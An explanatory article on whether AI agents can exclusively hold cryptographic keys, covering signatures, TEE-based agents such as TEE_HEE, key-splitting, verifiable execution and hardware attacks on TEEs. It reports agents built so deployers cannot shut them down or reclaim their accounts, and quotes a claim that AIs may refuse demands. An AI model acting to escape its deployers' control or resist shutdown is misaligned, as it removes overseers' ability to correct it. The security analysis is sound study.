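# Can AI agents own their weights, memory and assets through cryptographic keys?

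## What does it mean for an AI agent to hold a cryptographic key?

An AI agent is a language model joined to a program that gives it memory and tools and lets it act repeatedly. A person or company, called the deployer, starts the agent, which then carries out tasks such as answering messages, writing code or trading. Some developers have given agents cryptocurrency to spend, and a few have tried to ensure that only the agent's software can spend it and that no person, including the deployer, can take it back. Enthusiasts call such an agent "self-sovereign" if it also pays for its own operation without a continuing human sponsor. Some proposals extend the idea from money to the agent's online accounts, stored memory and even its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves.

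All of these proposals depend on the private key, a secret number used to produce digital signatures. Whoever can use the number can move the assets tied to it.

### One payment from start to finish

Each private key is paired with a public key, which the holder can share with anyone. Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), which US federal agencies follow, the holder uses the private key to generate a signature, and anyone with the public key can verify it. The scheme's security depends on the private key staying secret.

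Ethereum, a blockchain (a public ledger that many independent computers keep in step), uses a version of this called ECDSA. The private key is a random whole number $d$. Multiplying a fixed, publicly known point $G$ on an elliptic curve by $d$ gives the public key, $Q = dG$. A computer gets from $d$ to $Q$ in an instant, and nobody knows a practical way back. To sign a message, the software condenses it into a number $z$, picks a fresh secret number $k$, and computes

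$$r = x\text{-coordinate of } kG \pmod n, \qquad s = k^{-1}(z + rd) \pmod n$$

where $n$ is a fixed number belonging to the curve. The pair $(r, s)$ is the signature. A verifier who knows $Q$ but not $d$ works out $s^{-1}(zG + rQ)$. Because $Q = dG$, this comes to $s^{-1}(z + rd)G$, which is $kG$ again, so its $x$-coordinate matches $r$. Without $d$ there is no feasible way to make the match come out, and altering the message changes $z$ and breaks it. The equations contain a message, a key and a random number. They have no term for a person.

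Opening an account therefore requires no application. Software generates a random private key, derives the public key from it, and uses the last 20 bytes of the public key's hash (a kind of digital fingerprint) as the account's address, according to Ethereum's guide *Ethereum accounts*. The user holds the private key rather than the coins, which always stay on the ledger. A wallet is the software or hardware that stores the private key and signs with it.

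Suppose Bob wants to send Alice 1 ether (ETH), the example in Ethereum's guide *Transactions*. His wallet fills in Alice's address, the amount, a running count of his past transactions (the nonce) and the most he will pay in fees. It then signs the transaction and broadcasts it. The computers that receive it run a few checks. Avalanche's *Transaction Lifecycle*, which documents a similar blockchain, lists four: the signature is valid, the balance covers the payment and the fee, the nonce is the next in sequence, and the format is correct. Ethereum's software extracts the sender's address from the signature rather than looking Bob up, according to the Ethereum Foundation's specification.

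The transaction then waits in a pool until a validator, one of the computers that extend the ledger, includes it in a block. A simple transfer uses 21,000 units of computation ("gas"). The guide's example prices each unit at 200 billionths of an ether, so Bob pays a fee of 0.0042 ETH. His balance falls by 1.0042 ETH and Alice's rises by 1 ETH. The protocol destroys 0.00399 ETH of the fee, and the validator keeps the other 0.00021 ETH. Once the block later becomes final, reversing the payment would take an attack costing many billions of dollars.

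If a program takes Bob's place, every step works the same way. No field in the transaction records whether the sender is human, and no computer on the network checks, although the *Transactions* guide describes the sending account as one "managed by a human". The network treats a valid signature the same way whether it came from a thief, a payroll script or a language model. NIST's standard calls the party whose key made a signature the "claimed signatory", and any evidence linking that party to the key has to come from outside the signature.

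Ethereum also has accounts with no private key. A smart contract, a program that the blockchain stores and executes, can hold and send money under fixed rules. It acts only when it receives a transaction, which has to be signed with somebody's key.

### What a key reaches

The language model inside an agent does none of this arithmetic. Typically, it writes text that the surrounding program reads as a request to pay, the program assembles a transaction, and the wallet signs it. So "the agent holds a key" means that the program can use the key when the model's output calls for it. It is much harder to establish that the agent *alone* holds the key, because copying a number leaves no mark on the original. The developers of TEE_HEE, an agent from 2024 with its own X account and Ethereum address, make this point in a post for the AI company Nous Research. Nobody can check a developer's promise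 to forget a password they have seen.

The same post divides an agent into its "body", which is the memory, the program loop and the model, and its "property", which is its online accounts and wallets. The body can be public as long as nobody can tamper with it, while the property must be kept secret as well as protected from tampering. Counting funds separately from the other accounts makes five parts, and a key gives different control over each.

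| Part of the agent | Does a key control it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Funds on a blockchain | Directly | A valid signature moves them. A bank balance is out of reach. |
| Online accounts (email, social media) | Indirectly | A key can protect the password, but the company running the service can close the account. |
| Memory (logs, notes, databases) | Indirectly | Encryption hides the records and signatures expose tampering. Whoever runs the storage can still delete them. |
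| Program | Indirectly | A signature can show that the code is unaltered. The machine's operator can still switch it off. |
| Weights | Indirectly for a file the agent has; not at all for a hosted model | Encryption locks one copy and does nothing about the others. With a hosted model the file sits on a provider's servers. |

Only the first row describes a key with the power people usually mean when they talk about an agent owning itself. That power decreases quickly in the rows below, as TEE_HEE shows. Its developers took care over its wallet and accounts, but its language model ran elsewhere, and they openly said they were trusting OpenRouter, a service that passes queries to language models, to run the model faithfully.

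Signatures can still help with the lower rows. Nous Research suggests that an agent could sign each of its posts, so that readers would disregard any unsigned post. This would not require X's cooperation. X could delete the agent's posts but could not forge one.

### The valet and the car

A diner hands her car key to a restaurant valet, who parks the car. While he has the key, the valet has *control* of the car, the practical power to use it and to keep others from using it. He also has *custody*, since he is holding it for someone else and must return it. The diner keeps *ownership*, a right that a court will enforce against other people, including the valet. If he drives the car to another city without her permission, he still has control of it, but he is legally in the wrong.

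If the garage is full and the valet decides to park on the street instead, he is exercising *agency* in the sense that matters for AI, which is choosing what to do in light of some aim. (Lawyers also use the word to mean acting on another's behalf, which the valet is doing too.) Finally, the valet has *legal personality*, the legal capacity to hold rights and duties, own property, sue and be sued. The company that employs him also has it, although a company cannot physically turn a key, but a car does not, even if it can park itself.

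Control, custody and ownership can each exist without the others. A thief who clones a car key has control of the car without custody or ownership. A toddler who inherits the car owns it but cannot drive it. The closest case to a self-sovereign agent is a self-parking car with its only key locked in its glovebox, which would have control over itself, in a way, but no legal standing.

Writers on the subject often use "custody", "control" and "ownership" interchangeably. *Ethereum accounts* says the private key gives "custody" over funds, but means control. Nous Research claims "exclusive ownership" for its agent and defines true property as what one can independently defend. By that definition, a thief who can defend a stolen car owns it. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) is more careful, and borrows the political scientist Stephen Krasner's distinction between authority and control.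 Authority is a right that others recognise. A key supplies control, which an actor can exercise by force or technical means without that recognition.

Xu (2026) writes in *The Agent Economy* that current agents cannot hold assets, but also that anyone who generates a key pair can transact on a blockchain without anyone's approval. Both claims can be true if the first is about legal standing and the second is about control.

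### Self-funding software before language models

The idea of programs that earn and spend their own money is older than Bitcoin. In *autonomous agents*, a message to the cypherpunks mailing list, the cryptographer Adam Back (1998) proposed a market in processor time, bandwidth and disk space where programs would cover their own costs. They could send the profits to their creators or spend them on spreading further. Back also saw that a well-funded program could cover its costs while breaking into other people's machines. And if nobody expected the owners of rented machines to vet all the code they ran, whoever launched a legally risky service could spread the liability among those owners.

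Back did not say what currency the programs would use. Bitcoin supplied one that needed no bank, and Bitcoin Wiki's *Agent* traces the Bitcoin version of the proposal to a 2011 forum post by a user called julz and to Gregory Maxwell's replies in the same discussion. Maxwell (2011), in *StorJ*, applied the idea to a file-storage service. Customers pay in bitcoin to keep a file online. The service uses its revenue to rent space from another hosting company and start a copy of itself there. It lacks AI good enough to find new hosts, so it buys that knowledge from a human, who submits a script for installing StorJ somewhere new and puts up the starting costs. The parent copy tests the child, sends it customers and takes a share of its profits. Once the child has proved itself, the parent repays the investor with interest and gives the child control of itself.

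Two points in Maxwell's 2011 essay still hold. A copy of StorJ that moves to a new host has to take its wallet along, and Maxwell warned that a dishonest host could steal it. He also saw that holding a wallet would not settle legal ownership, which he treated as a separate task. StorJ might fill in the web forms to set up a corporation that owned its assets, which would make its autonomy "both a technical and legal reality".

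Mike Hearn, another Bitcoin developer, presented the idea at the Turing Festival in Edinburgh on 23 August 2013 (Duivestein, 2014, *The Future of Money*). His best-known example is a taxi that owns itself, which he described to the BBC in 2015 (*Could driverless cars own themselves?*). The car would bid for passengers, pay for its fuel, insurance and repairs, and hire programmers to improve its code. Cars with spare money would pool it to order new ones from a factory, and each new car would repay a "birth loan" to the cars that bought it. The cars would use something like bitcoin because its wallets aren't limited to people and organisations. Hearn called it a thought experiment and was not building it. David Bailey of Aston Business School could not see it happening, because big fleets would buy and produce more cheaply than a single car.

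Vitalik Buterin, later a co-founder of Ethereum, pointed out in *Bootstrapping A Decentralized Autonomous Corporation* (2013) that the owner of the machine running such a corporation's code could shut it down or rewrite it to send him all its money. The private key had to be usable without anyone having all of it. He suggested splitting it among, say, a thousand computers, so that any 501 of them could sign together but 500 could not.

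By May 2014 people were using the terms inconsistently, and Buterin (2014) tried to clarify them in *DAOs, DACs, DAs and More*. In his definition, an autonomous agent doesn't need any particular human to be involved or even to know that it exists. He gave the computer virus as an existing example. A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) has "automation at the center, humans at the edges", meaning that software makes the decisions and pays people for the work it cannot do. "DAO" has since come to mean an organisation that runs as smart contracts on an existing blockchain, according to the encyclopedia entry *Decentralised autonomous organisation*. The first such DAO to attract wide attention was a 2016 venture capital fund.

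All of these designs lacked judgement. The Bitcoin Wiki page calls its agents "merely dumb programs" that any human could easily scam, and much of the engineering it describes is meant to work around that. Language models changed this. By 2024, developers had put them in the role that Maxwell and Hearn had given to simple scripts. They did so first with Truth Terminal, a model with a following on X and a fortune in cryptocurrency, and then with TEE_HEE.

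### Why give an agent a key?

TEE_HEE's developers wanted proof that no human was interfering with the agent. They call the difficulty of proving this the "mechanical turk problem", after the eighteenth-century chess machine with a man hidden inside. Nous Research points out that a person had to copy and post Truth Terminal's text, so followers had to take that person's word that Truth Terminal had written it, although Hu and Rong describe it as running its account autonomously. A signature is evidence that an agent's program produced a message if only that program can use the signing key. The signature cannot prove that nobody else can use the key, so TEE_HEE relied on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor built to keep code and data hidden from the machine's operator.

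Payment is the more commercial motive. Banks want government identification, which software does not have. Xu adds that card processors charge around 30 cents plus a percentage, while an agent might want to pay a tenth of a cent for one query to a model. This is a good argument for giving agents wallets but a weak one for giving them exclusive control, since payment is just as convenient if the deployer keeps a copy of the key. Blockchain payments can also be expensive. At the prices in the Bob and Alice example, the fee would exceed a tenth of a cent unless ether cost less than 24 US cents. Xu's case depends on secondary networks that bundle many payments and bring the fee down to fractions of a cent.

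Other builders want the agent to outlast its deployer. Maxwell imagined StorJ running indefinitely with no human in control. Hu and Rong report that deployers cannot unilaterally shut down the agents they launched on Spore.fun, a platform where agents issue tokens and spawn new agents. Hu and Rong see resilience in this, but also a hazard, because responsibility for what an agent does is spread among designers, infrastructure providers, protocol governance and investors. A key helps an agent survive by letting it pay its bills, but it does not keep the machine on. TEE_HEE's developers conceded that they could unplug the one computer that ran it.

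The last motive is moral. The Nous Research post ends by presenting AIs as "genuine subjects" with a right to refuse demands that conflict with their interests. The same passage calls the agent a pet rock, so it is hard to tell how serious the claim is. The post gives no argument that TEE_HEE has interests, and the wallet is not evidence either way, since someone who thought the idea absurd could build the same one.

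## How can an agent hold a key that its operator cannot read?

An agent on an ordinary server can't hide a key from its operator (whoever runs the machine). The operator can read the disk, copy the working memory while the agent runs, or swap the agent's program for a different one. Encrypting the key only delays this, because the program has to decrypt the key to sign a payment, and the operator can then copy it from memory.

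Builders have tried to keep the key from the operator by running the agent on a processor whose contents the operator cannot read, as TEE_HEE's developers did, or by spreading the key over several computers, as Buterin suggested. Some would rather have the blockchain recognise the agent without any secret key.

### A key made inside the chip

Trusted execution environments (TEEs) come in two main kinds. Intel's SGX protects a single process in a region of memory called an enclave. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer running on a physical one, which suits ordinary software better. In both kinds, the processor blocks access to the protected memory, even by the machine's own operating system and the hypervisor, the software a cloud company uses to run its virtual machines. This description comes from *Dstack* (Zhou, Wang and Yin, 2025). Zhou, Wang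 and Yin work at Phala Network, which makes dstack, the software TEE_HEE ran on, so their paper is a good guide to the design but not a neutral assessment of its merits.

The program inside the TEE generates a private key $d$ and a public key $Q$, as any wallet does, and publishes $Q$. The private key stays in protected memory unless the program sends it elsewhere. The hardware stops the operator from reading the key, but it would not stop a badly written or dishonest program from printing the key to a log. So to know whether anyone else has the key, an outsider needs to know exactly which program is running.

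The TEE supplies this by *measuring* software as it starts. A measurement is a hash, the digital fingerprint from the previous section, and changing a single byte of the software changes it completely. On a dstack machine with an Intel TDX chip, each layer measures the next one and stores the result in a register that the operator cannot edit:

| Register | What it records |
|---|---|
| MRTD | The virtual machine's firmware |
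| RTMR0 | The virtual hardware's configuration |
| RTMR1 | The Linux kernel |
| RTMR2 | The main file system |
| RTMR3 | The application, and the key-management system it uses |

If an operator slips a spying kernel underneath an honest agent, RTMR1 comes out wrong.

On request, the hardware produces a signed report of these values, known as a quote. This is *remote attestation*. Nous Research names four parts of the quote that matter: the hash of the virtual machine, the hardware configuration (including whether the firmware is a version known to be secure), a chain of signatures leading back to Intel's public key, and a field that the program fills in for itself. The program can put its public key in that last field. Roughly,

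$$\text{quote} = \text{Sign}_{\text{chip}}(\text{software hashes},\ \text{hardware version},\ Q)$$

which ties the key $Q$ to one particular program on one genuine chip.

To check the quote, an outsider follows its signatures back to Intel, confirms that the firmware is current, and compares the quote's hashes with those she computes from the published source code. She must also read the code to confirm that it generates $d$ internally and never releases it. If every check passes, she can derive the agent's address from $Q$ and look up its money on the public ledger.

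Comparing the hashes is difficult because a quote covers the compiled file that the chip runs, and two people who compile the same source code can easily get trivially different files. Zhou and colleagues prefer to solve this with a "reproducible build", a compiling procedure that gives everyone the identical file. dstack's own operating system has one, but they find the approach often impractical for complicated applications. Their alternative is to compile the application inside a dstack machine, which fetches a stated snapshot of the source code, builds it, and has the hardware attest to the result. The outsider then no longer has to trust the developer's laptop, but she still has to trust whoever read the code because, as Zhou and colleagues concede, building a program faithfully also preserves any back door in its source code.

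### Restarts and changes of machine

A key that exists only in working memory disappears when the power goes off, and nobody can ever move the money again. The usual remedy is sealed storage. The program encrypts its private key and saves it to the ordinary disk, using an encryption key that the chip derives from a root key of its own:

$$K_{\text{seal}} = F(K_{\text{chip}},\ \text{program})$$

After a restart, the same program on the same chip gets the same $K_{\text{seal}}$ and can open the file. The operator has the file but not $K_{\text{seal}}$.

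No other chip can produce $K_{\text{seal}}$ either, even if it runs identical code. The agent therefore loses its wallet if the machine breaks, and cannot take the wallet elsewhere if the operator raises the rent. Zhou and colleagues add that the chip's root key can never be changed, so a chip whose root key has leaked stays unsafe even after Intel fixes the flaw that exposed it.

Dstack replaces the chip's root key with one that a network of computers holds, the dstack-KMS (for "key management service"). Each computer in the network runs in a TEE of its own. The network derives a separate set of keys for every application from the shared root key and the application's identifier,

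$$K_{\text{app}} = \text{HKDF}(K_{\text{root}},\ \text{id}_{\text{app}})$$

where HKDF is a standard one-way function. An agent starting up on a new machine sends the network its quote. The network compares the hashes with a list of approved programs, which a smart contract stores publicly, and hands over the keys if they match. Because the same inputs always give the same keys, the agent gets its old wallet back on hardware it has never used before, and the previous operator is left with a disk full of encrypted data.

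But someone has to decide which programs go on the list. Each application has its own contract for this. In Zhou and colleagues' example, a new version needs signatures from designated people, such as developers, security auditors and community representatives. Once enough of them sign, the network gives the new version access to everything the old one had.

If the signers approve a version of the agent that prints its private key, the network will give that version the key. I think this is the most important fact about the design for anyone who wants an agent to control its own money. Where the contract needs only the developer's signature, the developer can take the wallet back at any time with one public transaction, and every attestation will still be valid. An outsider therefore has to read the upgrade contract as carefully as the source code. A contract that allowed no upgrades would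 prevent this, but it would also make every bug permanent.

The key could also leak from the network's own computers. In the simpler of dstack's two versions, the first computer generates the root key and copies it to the others after checking their quotes. Any surviving computer can then restore the whole system, but breaking into any one of them exposes the root key and the wallet of every agent on the network. The other version splits the root key into shares, so an attacker must break into several computers at once. Zhou and colleagues write that they rely on TEEs only to confirm what software each computer is running, not for the fundamental security of the keys. This seems inconsistent with the simpler version, where every computer holds the complete root key in memory.

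If the root key leaks, dstack can switch to a new one. Both keys work while applications re-encrypt their data under the new key, and then the network destroys the old one. This protects stored files better than it protects money. A new key means a new blockchain address, and a thief who has the old key can still spend whatever is left at the old address, so the agent has to move its funds first.

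An operator could also shut the agent down and restart it from a copy saved last week, making it forget, for example, that it has spent its budget. Zhou and colleagues suggest giving each saved copy a counter that only goes up, and refusing to load any copy whose counter is too low. They leave this to the application's developers, who will need to store the latest count where the operator cannot roll it back.

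### How TEE_HEE took over its accounts

TEE_HEE went live on 29 October 2024, according to Phala Network's *We Know the Truth of AI Agent* (2024). Its builders came from Nous Research and from Teleport, a project at the blockchain research company Flashbots. The Ethereum wallet was easy to secure because the program could generate the private key inside the TEE and never pass it outside. The email and X accounts were harder because the people who had opened them knew the passwords.

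Nous Research describes the handover as follows:

1. The program in the TEE opens a web browser and asks the developers for the address and password of an email account at Cock.li. They chose this provider because an account there can have no recovery address, and because a script can easily change the password.
2. The program checks that the account has no recovery options, generates a new password and changes the old one to it.
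3. It logs in to X and sets another new password there. It makes the Cock.li address the account's linked email, then deletes any phone number, connected apps and open sessions.
4. It obtains an OAuth token, a pass that lets software read and post without using the password, and works through that from then on.

The deletions in step 3 matter as much as the passwords, because a developer whose phone number was still on the account could have asked X for a password reset, and an app he had connected months earlier might have kept posting.

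Immediately after the password change, the hardware issued a quote with the X account's name in the field that the program fills in. The published program can produce a quote with that name only after it has locked everyone else out, so the quote is evidence that the humans' old passwords no longer worked. From then on, TEE_HEE posted every 30 minutes. Its virtual machine had no administrator login, and the developers could do nothing to it except stop it.

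Besides the power plug, the developers admitted a bigger weakness, their reliance on OpenRouter for the language model. Attestation showed that the program posted whatever text came back from OpenRouter, but whoever controlled that text controlled what TEE_HEE said. (The model can also run inside secure hardware, as a later section discusses.) The developers did not discuss the email account, which is another weak point. A quote from an Intel chip contains no information about Cock.li's servers, and an administrator there could presumably have read a password-reset message from X.

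The bot's "exclusive ownership" of its accounts was also temporary. Seven days after launch, the program would print the account credentials to its debug log so that a human could recover the accounts or give them to another AI. This was a sensible precaution with an experimental bot, and the developers announced it openly. They describe no such release for the wallet key, so the humans could recover the X account but apparently not the ether.

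Nous Research tells sceptical readers to audit the code and compare it with the quote, but cites nobody who had done so. When it published the post, some of the links needed for this were still marked "TODO". The project's own notes, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, do link to the software image and the attestation.

### Who can stop the agent?

Crossmint, a company that sells wallets for agents, objects to keeping the key in a TEE in *The AI Agent Wallet Problem* (2025) because the agent's owner can't control the money without a back door. TEE_HEE's developers were pleased with that lack of control. Most of the alternatives to a TEE give some person control of the money.

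The crudest method is to leave the key in a file on the server, where the operator can read it and the agent or one of its tools may leak it. It is safer to use a managed signing service, whose provider keeps the key on its own systems and signs transactions requested by authorised programs. One reply to *Key Management for Autonomous AI Agents with Crypto Wallets*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, recommends Amazon's version because the agent never touches the key and the user can restrict what the agent may do.

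Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange, launched a service of this sort for agents on 11 February 2026. Reppel and Nickerson (2026) explain in *Introducing Agentic Wallets* that the user caps how much the agent can spend per session and per transaction. The private keys stay in TEEs within Coinbase's infrastructure, where the language model can't reach them. This differs from TEE_HEE, which used a TEE to keep the key from humans. According to Coinbase's developer documentation, the wallet opens with a one-time code sent by email, and Coinbase screens every transfer against US sanctions lists and blocks forbidden ones before they reach the blockchain.

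The agent's authority is delegated. It can spend only with a permission that the user sets and that Coinbase can override. Reppel and Nickerson promise "true self-custody", but the documentation for Base, the blockchain on which these wallets operate, uses the term "managed wallet", which is more accurate from the agent's side.

A smart-contract account can enforce limits on an agent's key through code on the blockchain. Algithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, calls an ordinary private key a "bearer asset", because whoever holds it has permission to use it. A contract that holds the money can instead recognise several keys and give each one different powers. In Crossmint's design, the agent's key is kept in a TEE and works within set limits, while the owner's key can halt the agent, withdraw the funds or change the rules. If the limit is $50 a day, a thief who copies the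 agent's key can take only that much each day until the owner notices and cancels the key, whereas an ordinary key would let him take everything at once.

The agent's key doesn't have to be in a trusted execution environment (TEE). In TON's *Agentic wallet contracts*, an unaudited developer preview, the agent keeps its key in a local configuration file and the user owns the contract. The operator could read that key, but could use it only to do what the contract allows the agent to do. A contract could also have no owner's key, and then no person could remove the limits or take the money back.

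| Arrangement | Who can read the key? | Who can move the funds? | Who can revoke the agent's access? | What must one trust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key in a server file | The operator, and anyone who breaks in | Anyone with a copy | Nobody can cancel a copy; a person with the key can empty the account first | Everyone with access to the server |
| Managed signing service, including Coinbase's Agentic Wallets (delegated authority) | Neither the agent nor its operator; the provider's systems hold it | The agent, within limits, and whoever can log in as the user | The user, or the provider by refusing to sign | The provider and the login |
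| TEE | Nobody, unless the program or the chip leaks it | The program inside | Whoever approves upgrades, if anyone; the operator can only switch it off | The chip maker, the code and the upgrade rules |
| Key split among several parties | No one party; enough of them together | Enough parties acting together | Enough parties refusing to sign | That few collude and most stay online |
| Smart-contract account with spending limits | Depends on where the agent's key is | The agent's key up to the limit, the owner's key beyond it | The owner, if the contract has one | The contract's code and the owner |

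Only the TEE, the split key and a contract without an owner can lock out every individual. Researchers have found serious security flaws in TEEs, which the next section covers, so it matters whether the other two methods could do this without a TEE.

### Is secure hardware necessary?

Nous Research claims that exclusive ownership is "only achievable via TEEs" (trusted execution environments), because the agent has to store a secret and compute with it. It rules out multi-party computation (MPC), zero-knowledge proofs and fully homomorphic encryption.

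In MPC, several computers work out a result together without showing each other their inputs. Applied to a wallet, it can create a private key that no machine has ever held. Three computers each pick a secret number, $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$, and publish only $d_1G$, $d_2G$ and $d_3G$. Anyone can add these up:

$$d_1G + d_2G + d_3G = (d_1 + d_2 + d_3)G = Q$$

This is a normal public key. Its private key is $d_1 + d_2 + d_3$, a sum that nobody has calculated. Signing takes more work, because the formula $s = k^{-1}(z + rd)$ multiplies one secret by another, so the computers have to exchange several rounds of messages. The result is an ordinary signature, which looks the same on the blockchain as one made by a single machine, even though three machines made it.

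With this simple sum, losing one computer means losing the money. Shamir's secret sharing, which dstack uses for its root key, avoids that. If the secret is 7, we can choose a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as $P(x) = 7 + 3x$, and give the three computers the points $P(1) = 10$, $P(2) = 13$ and $P(3) = 16$. Any two points fix the line and reveal the 7, but one point reveals nothing, because a line through it could cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use enormous numbers, and they replace the line with a curve to require more than two points.

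Cryptographers treat multi-party computation (MPC) as an alternative to a trusted execution environment (TEE). *Liquefaction* (Austgen, Fábrega et al., 2024) presents a wallet platform built around keys that nobody holds directly. It uses TEEs, but notes that MPC could in principle do the same, though less practically. *SPoCK* (D'Antona, Hoffmann and Pietrzak, 2026) treats MPC as a threat, because a voter who can lock up a voting credential with either technology can sell the use of it. Its countermeasure makes the voter compute a long chain of hashes one after another, which is very slow under MPC because the parties must exchange so many messages.

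The parties don't have to be fixed in advance, either. *Can a Blockchain Keep a Secret?* (Benhamouda, Gentry and colleagues, 2020) proposes depositing a secret with a blockchain, which would use it only under stated conditions. Small committees drawn from the network's participants hold shares of the secret and pass them on to new committees. Nobody knows who is on a committee until its members have done their work and erased their shares. The later conference version withstands an attacker who controls about a quarter of the participants at any one time.

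So the claim is wrong about private keys, but it holds up better in practice. If enough of the parties collude secretly, they can rebuild the key without leaving a trace. An outsider may also be unable to tell that the three computers belong to three different people. Attestation can at least show what software each computer is running, which is a good reason to combine the two methods, as dstack's split version does.

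The parties also need to know what to sign. If one machine runs the agent and the others sign whatever it sends them, that machine's operator controls the money. *Key Management for Autonomous AI Agents with Crypto Wallets* has every machine run its own copy of the agent and sign only what the copies agree on. This multiplies the computing bill. Language models also give different answers to the same question on different runs, so the copies will sometimes disagree about whether to buy even when no operator has tampered with them.

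Passwords are harder still, because logging in to X requires one browser to send the whole password. Some machine has to assemble it from its shares, unless the parties can jointly run the browser's encrypted connection. A TEE was probably the only workable choice for a bot with an X account in October 2024.

Zero-knowledge proofs also cannot hide a key from the operator of the machine that makes the proof. Such a proof shows that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs to the person checking, but the machine making the proof still needs those inputs. Homomorphic encryption lets a machine compute on data it cannot read, but somebody must hold the key that decrypts the result. Nous Research is right that neither technique can hide a wallet key by itself.

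But a wallet may not need a key. In another reply to *Key Management for Autonomous AI Agents with Crypto Wallets*, a forum member suggests a smart contract that holds the agent's money and stores a fingerprint of its code. The contract pays out whenever it receives a valid proof that this code produced the transaction. The operator gains nothing by reading everything on his machine, because there is no secret to steal. The program would then control the funds without a TEE, which directly contradicts the claim.

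The obstacle is the amount of computation required. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) estimates that proving a computation this way takes 100 to 10,000 times as much work as doing it. The paper cites a time of about 15 seconds for a single output of LeNet-5, a small image-recognition network with 61,000 parameters, while today's language models have billions. The forum post also considers obfuscation, which would scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody could read a key stored inside it, but this is even further from practical use.

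### Proving what the agent decided

Grigor and colleagues at Oxford have a more modest goal. They let the operator see everything and ask whether outsiders can detect when he passes off his own decisions as the agent's. Their system, VET ("verifiable execution traces"), starts from a public document that lists the agent's model and tools and how to check each one. The agent then supplies a record of its steps, with a proof for each.

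For a hosted model, a notary provides the proof. The operator's machine and the notary's machine use MPC to jointly run the encrypted connection to the model's provider, and neither can complete it alone. Only the operator's machine can read the reply. The notary signs a commitment to the conversation without seeing its contents, and the operator can later show parts of the conversation to an outsider while keeping passwords and private prompts hidden. If the operator changes the model's answer, it will no longer match the signed commitment.

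This partly fills the gap TEE_HEE left. A notary could have shown that a post came from OpenRouter, but not that OpenRouter ran the model it was supposed to. Grigor and colleagues assume that providers are honest.

The extra time is tolerable for an agent that acts occasionally. A short exchange with Claude Haiku 4.5 took 1.8 seconds directly and 2.5 seconds with a notary. By the 32nd message of a session, the notarised exchange took 6.6 seconds, because each request repeats the growing conversation. At that point, four of the five models tested had slowed more than threefold, although Grigor and colleagues give the typical slowdown as less than that. They suggest summarising older messages to keep the conversation short.

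They also built a trading agent, VeriTrade, which fetches prices and prediction-market odds, uses Claude Haiku 4.5 to decide what to do, and trades on a decentralised exchange. The market data is public, so a TEE that relays it and attests to it is enough. Each of the model's decisions goes through a notary, which takes 5.8 seconds; using the TEE instead would take 4.2 seconds. Anyone can check the proof that accompanies a trade.

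However, publishing proofs alongside trades does not stop an operator who has the trading key from trading without one. People would only learn of it afterwards, from the missing proof. To stop him, the money would have to be held in a contract that rejects transactions without a proof. Even then, he could delay the agent's decisions, present an old proof as new, or quietly drop outputs he dislikes. Grigor and colleagues describe full independence from the operator as "aspirational" for these reasons. For example, an operator who wants VeriTrade to sell can discard every decision to buy or hold, and each sale that gets through will still have a valid proof.

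## How can an agent lose control of its key or its money?

An agent can lose its money even if its private key sits in secure hardware. A thief might extract the key from the chip, change the program that uses the key so that it gives the money away, or persuade the agent's language model to pay him. These attacks need separate defences, because a chip that keeps a key secret still signs whatever the program inside it submits.

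### Extracting the key

In September and October 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on trusted execution environments (TEEs). All three use a cheap home-made device that the attacker attaches to the server's memory. The Battering RAM device costs less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop the attack. The devices for WireTap and TEE.fail, both from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, cost under $1,000 each. *TEE.fail* notes that earlier work had put the price of such equipment at around $170,000. Extracting the key took under 45 minutes with WireTap and about 15 with TEE.fail, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by a developer at Ritual, which is building a blockchain that uses TEEs.

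Two attacks from 2026 need no special equipment. Fabricked, which researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in April, defeats AMD's SEV-SNP through software alone, according to Tom's Hardware. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, describe BadFuse, which targets AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation to have SEV-SNP.

| Attack | Target | Equipment | What the researchers obtained | The maker's reply |
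|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Access to protected memory | Intel: out of scope, though a setting on newer chips can help |
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | An attestation key from a fully trusted machine | Intel: out of scope |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with newer DDR5 memory; Nvidia's protected GPUs indirectly | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from an AMD virtual machine | Intel and AMD: out of scope |
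| Fabricked (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | None | Full access to protected memory; forged attestations | AMD has issued updates, according to Shen and Qin |
| BadFuse (2026) | AMD EPYC Milan | None | The secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys | AMD: no action necessary |

The AMD result in TEE.fail is the most relevant to an agent's wallet. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a widely used implementation of ECDSA while it ran inside a protected virtual machine. Ethereum wallets also sign with ECDSA, so an operator with the same equipment could presumably take an agent's key while the agent made ordinary payments. The attack worked even though the implementation was "constant-time", meaning its running time reveals nothing about the key. AMD's *TDXRay*, a reply to a study of other leaks, recommends this precaution to developers.

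A stolen attestation key could do even more damage. The hardware signs its quotes with this key, so an attacker who has it can sign a quote for any program, even one running on an unprotected computer. Dstack's key network would accept the forged quote and release the agent's keys, possibly without the attacker ever touching the agent's own server. Chuang and colleagues report that they could break the hardware's guarantees for every application that relied on dstack. They also passed off a genuine Nvidia attestation from another computer as their own, so a provider could falsely claim to be running a model on protected Nvidia hardware.

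Breaking into one machine can be enough to expose a whole network. Every validator on Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its contracts' data encrypted, holds the same master key. Chuang and colleagues showed that an attacker who breaks into a single node can get that key. The simpler version of dstack's key network has the same weakness.

Intel said in response to the WireTap and Battering RAM attacks that its memory encryption was never meant to stop an attacker with physical access, and that it would not issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw. It kept to that position in *TEE.fail* (2025), its announcement about the later attack. The weakness is that these server chips always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no software update can change this. An older consumer version of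 SGX varied the encryption, but it was slow and is no longer made. *TEE Anchor* (2026) says that waiting for a hardware fix "is not realistic as of 2026".

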